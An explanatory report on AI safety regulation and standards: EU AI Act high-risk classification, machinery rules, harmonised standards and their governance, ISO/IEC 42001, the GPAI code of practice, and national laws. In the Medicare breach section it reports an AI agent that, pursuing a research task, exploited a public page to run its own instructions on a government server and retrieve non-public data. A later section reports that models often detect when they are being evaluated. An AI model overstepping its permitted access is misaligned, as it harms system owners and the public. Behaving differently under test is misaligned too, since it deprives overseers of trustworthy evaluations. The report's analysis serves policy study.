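The EU AI Act applies most of its requirements on training data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy only to high-risk AI systems. An AI system in a product is high-risk if it meets two conditions in Article 6(1). First, it must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, or be such a product itself. Second, that law must require a third-party conformity assessment, which normally means that an independent "notified body" checks the product before sale.

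In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act's definition of a safety component, postponed the high-risk rules and took machinery largely out of the Act's direct scope.

### Purpose or consequence

A component meets the amended definition if it fulfils a safety function, which now means that its "intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety", or if its failure or malfunctioning "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". The maker largely controls whether a component meets the first test, because it states the intended purpose in its instructions and sales material. The second test depends on what the product does when the AI goes wrong.

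The new Article 6(1a) excludes AI systems "solely used for non-safety related aspects" of functions such as convenience, automation, efficiency and quality control. Article 6(1b) overrides the exclusion for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, so a maker cannot keep the exclusion by calling such a system an efficiency tool. The override doesn't mention property, although the definition of "safety component" covers damage to it. An optimiser whose failure could ruin a warehouse's stock but not hurt anyone might therefore stay excluded.

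The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out in May, before the amendment, but use the same two tests:

| AI system | Its stated purpose | What a failure could do | Safety component? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera system in a robot cell | Stop the robot before it hurts someone | Leave the robot running | Yes, because of its purpose |
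| Burner control in a household gas appliance | Save gas | Cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide | Yes, if the design allows this |
| Heating scheduler | Save energy | Leave the house cold | No |
| Lift door control | Move passengers efficiently | Close the door on someone | Yes |
| Crop sprayer | Use less chemical | Spray people nearby | Yes |
| Crop yield forecaster | Help the farmer plan | Give a wrong forecast | No |

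The European Commission reads "failure" broadly, to include missed detections, false alarms, drift and misclassification. This reading covers learned components that are dangerous even though nothing has broken. A crop sprayer that ignores a person in the field has a functional insufficiency in the sense of ISO 21448, and the draft guidelines still treat it as a safety component.

The legal term is also broader than "safety function" in IEC 61508. A functional safety analysis would treat the gas burner's optimiser as part of the ordinary control system, and engineers would look for a separate device to cut off the gas. Under the AI Act, the optimiser itself may be a safety component. The draft guidelines also include software that predicts when safety-related parts will wear out. TR 5469 would place this software at usage level A2 because it cannot make safety decisions by itself.

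### A route planner that could hit a worker

Suppose a company sells a warehouse robot with a learned route planner, which it advertises as a way to shorten trips. The planner has no safety function because nobody intends it to prevent injuries, so whether it is a safety component depends on the second test.

The robot has a conventional laser scanner that can stop it, so most planning errors only waste time. But with the same reaction time and brakes as the earlier warehouse robot, it needs about 1.6 metres to stop from 1.5 metres per second. If the planner sends it past the end of a shelf at full speed and a worker steps out 1 metre ahead, the robot will still be moving at about 1.1 metres per second when it hits the worker. Such an error would endanger someone, so the planner is a safety component despite its stated purpose.

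The company could change that answer by adding a conventional limiter that slows the robot near every blind corner, whatever route the planner chooses. The European Commission requires the danger to be more than "a theoretical possibility" in the particular product. With the limiter in place, the company could argue that a bad route no longer puts anyone at greater risk.

Even without the limiter, the planner would probably not be high-risk, because it would also have to meet the second condition. For machinery, the draft guidelines base this condition on a list in Annex I of the Machinery Regulation, which includes certain saws and presses, devices that detect people, and some safety functions that use machine learning. Driverless warehouse vehicles as such are not on the list. A planner that can cause an injury but performs no safety function would therefore not make the robot high-risk.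 If the company let the planner shrink the scanner's stop zone, the planner would become part of a safety function and could be high-risk.

A lift door control with a similar kind of error is treated differently, because EU law requires independent assessment of lifts. The AI Act adopts the decisions made in each product law about which products need outside scrutiny. This keeps the category small, but most of those decisions predate learned software. The robot's maker must still address the blind corner under the general safety requirements for machinery, but the AI Act's rules on data and testing don't apply.

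### When "third-party" does not mean a third party

Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it applies harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. The European Commission still treats these products as meeting the third-party condition, because the law marks them as needing extra scrutiny. It cites the new Toys Safety Regulation, under which the manufacturer's choice of procedure does not affect whether the AI in a toy is high-risk. A high-risk toy may therefore go on sale without a notified body having examined it.

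The amended Article 43(3) keeps this option open only if the manufacturer also applies harmonised standards, or specifications from the Commission, that cover all of the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems. No such set exists yet, because the only AI Act standard the Commission has cited concerns quality management, which is in a different part of the Act. If the high-risk rules applied today, the toy maker would have to go to a notified body.

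### Section A and Section B

Annex I has two sections, and they lead to very different duties.

| | Section A | Section B |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Lifts, toys, medical devices, gas appliances, radio and pressure equipment | Aircraft, cars, trains, marine equipment and, since July 2026, machinery |
| Source of the AI requirements | The AI Act, alongside the product law | The product law, once the Commission has added them |
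| Who assesses the product | The usual body under the product law, which also checks the AI requirements | The sector's usual authority or assessment body |

Only a few articles of the AI Act apply to Section B products, including the classification test in Article 6(1) and a rule on real-world trials. An AI lane-keeping system in a car is a safety component because it could steer into another vehicle, but its maker does not have to follow the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. The requirements are to come through vehicle approval law instead.

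Aircraft and cars are in Section B because authorities already approve each design, often under rules agreed with other countries, and a second approval system could contradict the first. The European Union stresses in its recital on aviation that the AI requirements should not interfere with the sector's existing governance and enforcement.

The AI Act constrains aviation rules less than machinery rules. When the Commission writes certain aviation rules about AI safety components, the Act's technical requirements "shall be taken into account", so the Commission may depart from them for a good reason. EASA's draft rules on learning assurance are the first to result from this arrangement.

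### Machinery from January 2027

The Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. The amending law requires the Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI through delegated acts, which it adopts under powers from the Parliament and the Council. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028. They must provide a level of protection consistent with the AI Act and reflect its technical requirements for high-risk systems, as well as its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

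The Commission will need to finish well before the deadline, because the Parliament and the Council have two months to object to each act and can extend this by another two. An act sent to them after early April 2028 could miss the deadline.

Standards for the new requirements may take longer still. Until the Commission cites standards or adopts specifications on high-risk AI under the Machinery Regulation, a manufacturer can use the AI Act's standards or specifications instead. An AI system that complies with them will be presumed to meet the corresponding machinery requirements. This presumption is of little use so far because the standards that matter most for a robot's person detector are still drafts.

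The Machinery Regulation also has rules of its own for "self-evolving behaviour", which apply from January 2027 without any delegated act:

- The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards that could arise as the machine's behaviour evolves in the intended way, as far as they are foreseeable at the time of sale.
- The control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.
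- The machine must be able to record data on safety-related decisions by its software. The data must remain available for a year after collection so that an authority can check compliance.
- It must be possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.
- Where machine learning with self-evolving behaviour performs a safety function, a notified body must take part in the assessment.

A warehouse robot that learned a route through the staff canteen would break the second rule, even if it hit nobody. The Regulation does not forbid learning in service, whereas TR 5469 allows a model in a safety function to learn only during development.

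"Self-evolving" clearly describes a network that keeps learning after sale, but it may not cover one whose weights are frozen. A manufacturer could argue that a frozen network no longer evolves, and so avoid compulsory assessment by a notified body. A regulator could reply that the rule is aimed at behaviour that came from training, whose dangers remain after training stops. The regulator's reading gives better protection, since most of the difficulties with learned components, such as missing data and the lack of a specification, also affect frozen networks.

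### When the other rules apply

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026 for most systems and a year later for AI in products. The European Union postponed them because standards, national authorities and assessment bodies were not ready.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where Section A product laws already give equal protection, so that particular AI Act duties can be limited |
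| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules apply to the uses listed in Annex III, such as biometric identification and recruitment |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for certain notified bodies under Section A laws to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules apply to AI in Section A products, and the machinery requirements must apply by now |

A company that sells at least one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can also keep selling the same type and model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. A lift maker that sold its first AI door control in July 2028 could still sell identical ones in 2035.

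This gives the company a reason not to improve a learned component. If retraining the door control to recognise children better counted as a significant change, the company would have to bring the whole system into compliance. Authorities could reduce this problem by treating narrow safety fixes as minor, but the law does not define "significant".

### From a request to a presumption

The AI Act states its requirements in general terms. A high-risk system must, for instance, have an appropriate level of accuracy. A company that wants more certainty can follow a harmonised standard, which gives it a presumption of conformity once the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal. In its February 2026 reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission describes how a standard gets there:

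1. The Commission sends a standardisation request to the European standards bodies. It sent CEN and CENELEC a first request on AI in 2023, before the Act was final, and an amended one in 2025.
2. Experts in their joint AI committee, JTC 21, write a draft. Commission officials attend as observers and explain the law, but they do not draft or vote.
3. The national standards bodies hold a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment, and later take a formal vote.
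4. The Commission checks whether the finished standard meets the request and covers the legal requirements.
5. If it does, the Commission adopts a decision that cites the standard in the Official Journal. The presumption starts here. Publication by CEN and CENELEC is not enough.
6. A member state or the European Parliament can object afterwards. The Commission then decides whether to keep the citation, restrict it or withdraw it.

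The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* makes clear that the presumption of conformity extends only to the requirements the standard covers. A robot maker that follows a standard on logging, for example, is not presumed to meet the accuracy requirements. The company can instead prove compliance in its own way, but it then has to persuade the assessor that its method is good enough. An authority can still challenge a company that followed the standard, but it has to show what is wrong.

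The Commission has chosen to use its own staff for the fourth step instead of the outside consultants it often uses. The staff's checklist requires clear wording and reproducible tests. It also favours requirements on the product over requirements on the company's staff and resources, which suits a standard for pressure valves better than one for quality management systems.

### One citation and several drafts

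EN 18286:2026, on quality management, is the first of these standards to complete the process. The tracking service Digital Policy Alert dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its citation to 14 October, more than three years after the Commission's first request. The standard applies to providers of AI systems in any sector, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026).

The standard supports Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires a provider to have documented processes for matters such as design, testing, data and corrective action. A provider that follows the standard is presumed to have an adequate quality management system, but this presumption does not cover how well its products perform, such as whether a person detector recognises someone crouching behind a pallet.

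| Document | Subject | Position |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286:2026 | Quality management | Cited in October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft, sent out for public enquiry in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Draft |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | Draft |

The two parts of prEN 18229 form a "trustworthiness framework". Part 2 matters most to a robot maker because it deals with how well the network performs. prEN 18228 incorporates some of prEN 18229-1 into its own requirements, so a company cannot fully apply prEN 18228 without prEN 18229-1.

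The European Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their scope, their level of detail and how they fitted together. A year later it was still concerned about the delay. It could write "common specifications", which have the same legal effect as cited standards, but said it had no plans to. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. Guidance would help companies understand their duties but would not give them a presumption of conformity.

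### Injury and rights in one risk process

Most safety standards deal only with harm to people, property or the environment, but prEN 18228 also covers fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. Its enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), bases its method on product safety and takes several definitions from medical device standards.

The provider follows the same process for risks of injury and risks to rights. It identifies hazards, estimates the risks, reduces them and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In both cases, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Damage to property or the environment counts when it can affect people's health, safety or rights. The provider must set objective criteria for the risk it will accept, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

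This works reasonably well when harm to rights resembles an injury. Suppose a camera system must stop a robot in time in all but one encounter in 1,000. It stops too late in one in 50 encounters with wheelchair users, who account for 2 percent of the total, and in 6 in 10,000 of the others. The overall rate is

0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0006 ≈ 0.00099

which meets the limit, although wheelchair users face about 33 times the risk of everyone else. An analysis of injuries alone could accept this, but an analysis of discrimination should not. Here, considering rights also makes the machine physically safer.

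The method suits other rights less well. A camera that films every worker all day interferes with their privacy whenever it works as designed, so the maker learns nothing by estimating the probability of interference. The test under European human rights law is instead whether an interference has a legitimate aim and is necessary and proportionate to that aim. A maker might have to show that a sensor that cannot identify people would protect workers less well.

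The drafters seem to have recognised the difference, because the draft has an annex on rights, with a section on setting acceptability criteria for "fundamental rights interferences" and another on how the protection of rights varies. But the annex is informative, so it contains no requirements. A company could ignore it and still comply with the standard by setting its own criteria for privacy and writing down its reasons. That may be tolerable for a robot, where injury is usually the greater danger, but it is harder to defend for recruitment software, whose provider would use the same standard and whose main risks concern rights.

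### Does the move to sector law remove duplication or leave a gap?

Supporters of the machinery arrangement say that a manufacturer should not have to satisfy two laws about the same safety device. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from the French occupational-risk organisation EUROGIP, explains that a manufacturer should no longer need separate assessments for its AI component and the complete machine. The two laws also define "safety component" differently, so engineers could have classified the same part in two ways.

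The AI Act lets companies add AI risks to their existing risk and quality management systems, and the usual assessment body can check the requirements of the Act and of product law together. A critic can argue that this already solves the problem of duplication. The European Commission wrote in May 2026 that these mechanisms avoid "any possible duplication of compliance efforts". The amending law is inconsistent on this point. One recital states that the AI Act complements product laws without duplicating them, while another, on machinery, warns of possible overlaps.

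The move also leaves some overlap between the two laws. A machine builder must still use Article 6(1) of the AI Act to find out whether its AI is high-risk, and then turn to the Machinery Regulation for the consequences, though mostly with one assessment.

Machinery will have no full set of AI requirements between January 2027 and August 2028, but under the amended timetable the AI Act would not have applied to it before August 2028 either. The risk is that the Commission finishes the delegated acts late. The machinery requirements cannot start without them, whereas the AI Act's requirements are already written and would have started automatically.

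There may also be gaps in content. The list of AI Act provisions that the delegated acts must reflect leaves out at least two that matter for robots:

- **Article 25** requires the supplier of an AI model or component to agree in writing to give the maker of a high-risk system the information and technical access it needs. A robot maker that buys a ready-trained network may otherwise be unable to find out what data the supplier used.
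- **Article 26** sets duties for the organisation that uses a high-risk system, such as assigning competent people to oversee it. In a warehouse, that is the employer.

Supporters have a fair reply to the second point, because workplace safety law already requires employers to train staff and control risks. Their reply to the first, that a robot maker can ask for the information in its contract, is weaker because a small company may have little power over a large supplier. The Commission could go beyond the list, but its mandate is to add "health and safety requirements" for machinery, which may not cover a supplier's duties or privacy.

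The arrangement removes a burden, since one assessment is cheaper than two, and a machinery specialist is more likely to notice the blind corner. As EUROGIP points out, however, its effect depends on delegated acts that do not exist yet. The Union chose a more cautious method for Section A products, where the Commission can lift a particular AI Act duty only if the product law gives at least equal protection. A duty the Commission overlooks therefore stays in force for Section A products but disappears for machinery.

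### Should private committees fill in the law?

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, and the standards written by their joint committee, JTC 21, will largely determine what the AI Act's general requirements mean in practice. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held in *James Elliott Construction* that harmonised standards form part of EU law. In 2024 the court found an overriding public interest in letting people read them.

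Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that standards with this much legal force should come from an open and balanced process, and that a few large companies dominate the work on AI. It wanted the public to know who employs the experts and who the consultants' clients are, and to have access to the minutes and working papers. *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* (Cofone, 2026) makes the related argument that AI providers increasingly set the standards for judging their own systems.

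The European Commission replied that turning legal requirements into technical ones takes industry expertise, and that industry will be the main user of the results. It rejected extending the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to the committee, because they would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. It also pointed to existing safeguards, including its own review and the right of member states and the Parliament to object.

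Evidence on who takes part in JTC 21 is limited. A March 2025 questionnaire within the committee found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. This counts against the claim that industry fills most of the seats. But "independents" could include consultants with industry clients, and the Commission gives neither the number of replies nor a figure for each group. The committee's membership list shows only which national body appointed each expert, so outsiders cannot use it to check the breakdown. A headcount also does not measure influence, because an expert whose employer pays for the work can attend more meetings and write more of the text than a volunteer.

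The evidence about who holds certain positions is better. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, leads the working group on the risk management and quality management standards. The European Trade Union Confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group, and according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) it contributed to EN 18286 from the start. The environmental group ECOS mostly follows the work.

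All four receive EU money for their work on standards of every kind:

| Organisation | Average EU funding per year |
|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | €833,000 |
| European Trade Union Confederation | €366,000 |

These sums allow the groups to take part, but AI is only one of many subjects they have to cover. The Commission acknowledges that the cost and length of the process still make it hard for them to contribute.

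On 25 November 2026 the Ombudsman closed the inquiry without finding maladministration. The Ombudsman accepted that the Commission holds the standards bodies to account and reviews the content of standards before approving them, and encouraged it to press those bodies for more transparency (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). The decision leaves open whether the Commission's job should be arranged in this way.

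The Commission's argument for secrecy is its least convincing. It says that releasing drafts, agendas and minutes would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. That is a plausible reason to withhold a nearly finished draft, but not a list of experts and their employers, which nobody could use in place of a standard. Experts may speak more freely if nobody can quote them by name, but publishing their affiliations without attributing remarks to them would protect that freedom and show the public who took part.

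A private committee is also better suited to some questions than others. Engineers from industry are well placed to decide how a robot should log its decisions or how to test a camera in poor light, and officials working alone would probably do it worse. But how much discrimination or surveillance people should have to accept is a political question, and engineers have no special authority on it. In prEN 18228, the committee avoids answering it only by leaving it to each provider. Elected legislators could set those limits themselves, or instruct the Commission to set them in common specifications, and leave the test methods to JTC 21.

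## Management systems and general-purpose AI: rules without a defined machine or task

TR 5469 gives two definitions of risk. The engineering definition, from IEC 61508, combines the probability of harm with its severity. The other, from ISO 31000, a general standard on risk management, is the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". ISO/IEC considers both valid for AI but uses only the engineering definition in the rest of the document.

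Suppose a company sells pharmacies a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. Under the engineering definition, the risk depends on how often the chatbot recommends a dangerous dose and how badly that could hurt someone. Under the ISO 31000 definition, a late launch or the loss of a big customer is also a risk, because it could keep the company from meeting its objectives. Unexpectedly strong sales count too, because the ISO definition includes positive effects.

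An engineer could assess a chatbot's danger to patients without knowing who made it, but assessing its effect on objectives requires knowing whose objectives they are. Standards that define risk as an effect on objectives therefore set requirements for an organisation, and auditors certify how the organisation works instead of certifying the chatbot. The two kinds of risk overlap if the organisation makes patient safety one of its objectives, but the organisation then decides how much that objective matters.

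### ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework

The main standard of this kind for AI is ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), known as ISO/IEC 42001. It applies to any organisation that provides or uses products or services with AI, from a laboratory that trains models to a shop that buys a chatbot. The maker of the pharmacy chatbot would have to:

1. decide which parts of the company the management system covers;
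2. adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities;
3. assess and treat its AI risks, and separately assess the chatbot's impact on people;
4. provide competent staff, other resources and documentation;
5. monitor the results, run internal audits and have senior managers review them;
6. correct failures and keep improving the system.

An annex lists control objectives and controls. The clauses follow the same structure as ISO's standards on quality, security and privacy management, so a company that already uses one of those can extend its existing management system.

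ISO/IEC explains that ISO/IEC 42001 "avoids specific guidance on management processes", and companies can choose their own methods. The clause on risk assessment requires them to consider consequences for the organisation, individuals and societies, but does not explain in detail how, according to *How to carry out ISO 42001 AI risk assessments*, a guide by the software vendor Scrut. Adams's *Lessons from businesses on using ISO/IEC 42001* reports that early adopters told the British Standards Institution they treat AI risks like any other risk but find them more subjective. Two competent teams could therefore rate the same chatbot differently and both comply with the standard.

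The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards institute NIST published in January 2023, is voluntary. It divides risk management into four functions. For a chatbot that gives medical advice, "map" means working out who will use it and what could go wrong, "measure" means testing how often it recommends a dangerous dose, and "manage" means deciding which problems to fix and whether to release it. "Govern" covers the policies and responsibilities behind the other three.

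NIST has matched the framework's outcomes to clauses in the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, and the two largely overlap. For example, one outcome is that a company has procedures for deciding how much risk management it needs "based on the organization's risk tolerance". NIST matches this to the clauses on assessing and treating risk. The practical difference is that ISO/IEC 42001 has requirements an auditor can check, whereas NIST issues no certificates for its framework.

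### What a certificate shows about a system

Microsoft has independent auditors regularly check Microsoft 365 Copilot, its AI assistant for office work, against ISO/IEC 42001. Such a certificate shows customers that an outsider examined how the company manages AI risks within a stated scope, but it does not give the assistant's error rate. If the pharmacy chatbot recommended a dangerous dose in one answer out of 500, its maker could still hold a valid certificate, provided it had assessed that risk by its own method and recorded why it accepted the result.

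A certificate may cover only part of a company, because ISO/IEC defines "organization" as only the part of a larger body that the management system covers. Security and privacy audits have similar limits. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) shows that in July 2026, six of the company's eight enterprise products were covered by all three listed audit programmes, and each of the other two was covered by only two. An agent that a company uses only in its own research might not be covered by any certificate.

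Management system certificates usually last three years, with a check each year. A company that released a new model every two months could therefore release 18 models under one certificate, whereas a type approval for a car covers one design. Supporters of certification can reply that a good process improves all 18 models, while testing the first reveals little about the last. This is a fair argument for requiring both certification and testing. A company with a working complaints process will probably be quicker to correct a model that gives a dangerous dose, but somebody still has to test each model for that fault.

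SIST's *Information technology* (2026) lists a Slovenian edition of ISO/IEC 42001 with the European "EN" prefix. The EU's presumption of conformity for quality management comes from a different standard, EN 18286, so an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not provide it.

### Why general-purpose models do not fit functional safety

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, and other companies can build it into many systems. The same model might draft a letter, write code for a bank and operate a web browser as an agent, a system that takes a series of actions to complete a task. Functional safety does not suit such a model well.

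IEC 61508 has engineers assess the risks of a product's intended use and its reasonably foreseeable misuse. Engineers can list most of a warehouse robot's uses and misuses in a few weeks, but the developer of a general-purpose model does not know most of its uses in advance. Khlaaf argued in 2023 that such models have too many applications for anyone to evaluate their risk without a defined operating envelope.

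**A general-purpose model may have no equipment under control.** A model that only produces text has no machine or plant for a safety function to keep in a safe state. If a company puts the same model in a robot, the robot becomes the equipment and the usual machinery standards apply.

A chatbot that recommends a fatal dose can cause harm as functional safety defines it, but leaked data, discrimination and political manipulation mostly fall outside that definition.

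**Turning the system off may not undo what it did.** A robot that stops moving no longer endangers anyone nearby, but if an agent has already copied a file or sent an email, the consequences remain after someone shuts it down.

A low failure rate is also less reassuring when a system is used many times. At the strict end of SIL 4, a safety function may fail once in 100,000 demands. If each run of an agent counted as a demand, a billion runs at that rate would produce 10,000 failures.

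### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, an AI agent run by OpenAI broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent found a way to run its own instructions on the Medicare statistics server through the public reporting page. It retrieved public and non-public data, read parts of program files and settings, and created a small test file.

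In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for the breach, which it says happened "during internal training and evaluation". The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records, personal information or credentials.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

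Most existing standards and rules would have done little about it:

| Document | Would it have applied? |
|---|---|
| IEC 61508 and TR 5469 | Hardly. The agent controlled no machinery for OpenAI, and nobody reported an injury or physical damage |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Yes, if OpenAI had adopted it and included internal research in the scope |
| NIST framework | Yes, as voluntary advice |
| ISO/IEC 27001, on information security | Mainly to each organisation's protection of its own information, so more directly to Services Australia |
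| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Probably not, even in Europe |

The high-risk uses on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include exam scoring, recruitment, credit decisions and safety components in transport. The agent was researching medical spending, which resembles none of these. The danger came from how the agent carried out this harmless task.

Of the standards, ISO/IEC 42001 comes closest to covering an agent with internet access that breaks into someone else's computer, because a risk assessment under it could have included that risk. But an auditor could have found the assessment complete and up to date without testing the agent.

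The conventional limiter is a design idea from functional safety that is still useful. For an agent, it could be a filter that allows connections only to approved websites. This filter might not have stopped the breach, because the agent attacked through a public page that it had a good reason to visit. A filter that tried to recognise harmful requests would have the same trouble as a monitor that has to recognise pedestrians. OpenAI could instead have given the agent downloaded copies of public data and no live connection. That limit is much simpler to enforce, but it would rule out research that depends on the live web.

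### The EU code of practice

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. The strictest apply to models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to meet these duties, which also bind providers that don't sign it. Its safety and security chapter has ten commitments. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

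The chapter names four risks that every signatory must examine: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Much of the work resembles practice in older safety-critical industries:

| What the provider does under the code | Counterpart in safety engineering |
|---|---|
| Identifies risks and models how they could cause harm | Hazard analysis |
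| Sets criteria for acceptable risk, with a safety margin | Tolerable risk target |
| Explains why the risk is acceptable and what would invalidate that explanation | Safety case with performance indicators |
| Monitors the model and reports serious incidents by a deadline | Monitoring in service and accident reporting |
| Assigns responsibility for risks inside the company | Safety management system |

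*Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), by DG CNECT, the Commission department responsible for digital policy, examines the last row. A provider has to allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. For the risk of cyberattacks, a board committee might oversee the work and the head of research might own the risk, while a risk officer would support and monitor the research team and an internal auditor would check whether the arrangement works. The people responsible also need money, staff, computing power and access to information, and the provider must promote a healthy risk culture. DG CNECT links these measures to best practice in other safety-critical industries.

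The code gives the auditor a clear role but, as with the Nimrod's independent adviser, that does not guarantee a thorough review. The code also leaves providers to set their own criteria for acceptable risk, as ISO/PAS 8800 does for carmakers.

The deadlines for reporting incidents are more precise. A provider has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The clock starts when the provider learns of the model's involvement. If a five-day deadline for the Medicare breach had started on 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report it by 17 August. But the report would have gone to European authorities, not to the owner of the server. It is unclear whether the code would cover a breach outside the EU by an internal agent, or whether this breach was serious enough to require a report.

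### Five national approaches

Countries outside the EU differ mainly in whether they compel developers to do anything before harm occurs.

| Country | Scope | Who must act | Evidence | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Binding rules since 2023 for generative AI services to the public | Service providers | Security assessment and algorithm filing for services that could influence public opinion | Warnings, suspension, and penalties under other laws |
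| South Korea | Binding law since January 2026 on "high-impact" uses, generative AI and very large models | AI developers and service companies, including many foreign ones | Risk management plans, user notices and records | Fines of up to 30 million won (about $20,000), after a grace period |
| Japan | A 2025 law to promote AI, with voluntary guidelines | Companies are expected to cooperate with the government | No compulsory safety file | No fines under the law; the government can investigate and advise |
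| United States | No general federal law; the NIST framework is voluntary. California has had a binding law on the largest models since January 2026 | In California, developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for those with revenue above $500 million | Published safety framework and incident reports, normally within 15 days | In California, up to $1 million per violation |
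| Britain | No general AI law; regulators apply existing laws in their own fields | Depends on the field | Depends on the field; the AI Security Institute tests models by agreement | Only under existing laws |

A large developer is likely to take a rule more seriously if the penalty is larger. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine is $600 million, about 30,000 times South Korea's. A small fine can still matter if it brings bad publicity or comes with an order to correct the problem.

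An incident can also fall outside a binding law's definitions. California's main categories of critical safety incident require an injury, a death or a catastrophic risk, so the Medicare breach would probably not have qualified. The state's law covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if the deception greatly increases catastrophic risk.

Australia had no dedicated AI safety law at the time of the Medicare breach. On 10 November 2026 the government announced plans for a regulator that could penalise companies for refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report cybersecurity incidents "rapidly", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It is also considering making it a crime for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by an AI model. The company's safety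 procedures would then be important evidence in court. The Australian Computer Society asked where the people qualified to test the models would come from.

### Does safety engineering still work here?

Supporters of applying safety engineering to general-purpose models point out that many of its methods need neither a failure rate nor a complete specification. One such method is systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA). Analysts diagram who or what controls each part of a system, then ask what happens if each control action is missing, comes when it should not, comes at the wrong time, or lasts too long or too short. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied the method to a published sketch of a safety case for an AI agent and found that it could identify causes of harm that less structured analysis may miss.

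The same questions apply to the Medicare breach. One control action is an alert to OpenAI's staff when an agent enters a system without permission. An analyst would ask what happens if the alert comes late, and would then look for ways to detect a break-in sooner than a review weeks later would. The analysis starts from the harm and the controls, so it does not require a list of everything the model can do.

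In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) make a political argument for established safety methods. They contend that AI companies and some AI safety organisations have replaced these methods and their terms with vague alternatives, and so have taken decisions about acceptable risk away from the public. On this view, a model that is too general for a hazard analysis should be approved only for a narrower use, just as a carmaker could not avoid a safety assessment by arguing that its car might be driven on too many different roads.

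The case against applying these methods to general-purpose AI is strongest for test evidence. Safety engineers normally assume that test inputs resemble those in service, but an attacker searches for inputs that cause failures, so the failure rate measured in tests is a poor guide to what the attacker will achieve. Suppose a model gives dangerous help with a cyberattack in response to one harmful request in 100,000. A developer could easily test 100,000 random harmful requests and see no failure. An attacker who automatically tries a million variations should find about ten that work, and can then use and share them.

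Unlike a pressure valve, an AI model may behave differently because it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models could tell records of tests from records of real interactions. The best model scored 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, while people scored 0.92. This ability weakens any safety case that relies on good test behaviour, although it does not prove that a model will behave better during a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a panel of experts, also found that reliable testing before release had become harder, partly because models more often distinguish tests from real use.

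In *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined an argument that a model is not capable enough to help with cyberattacks. They had trouble quantifying how much confidence the argument deserved, but the attempt improved it by exposing weak points. This supports using safety cases to find gaps, but not treating a finished one as proof that the risk is below a particular figure.

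These objections are strong reasons not to give a general-purpose model a SIL, but much weaker reasons not to analyse its hazards. A break-in by an agent was a foreseeable hazard in June 2026. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from the prime minister's department (PM&C), describes such incidents as "warnings months ago" that have since become reality. OpenAI could have planned for such a break-in without knowing its probability.

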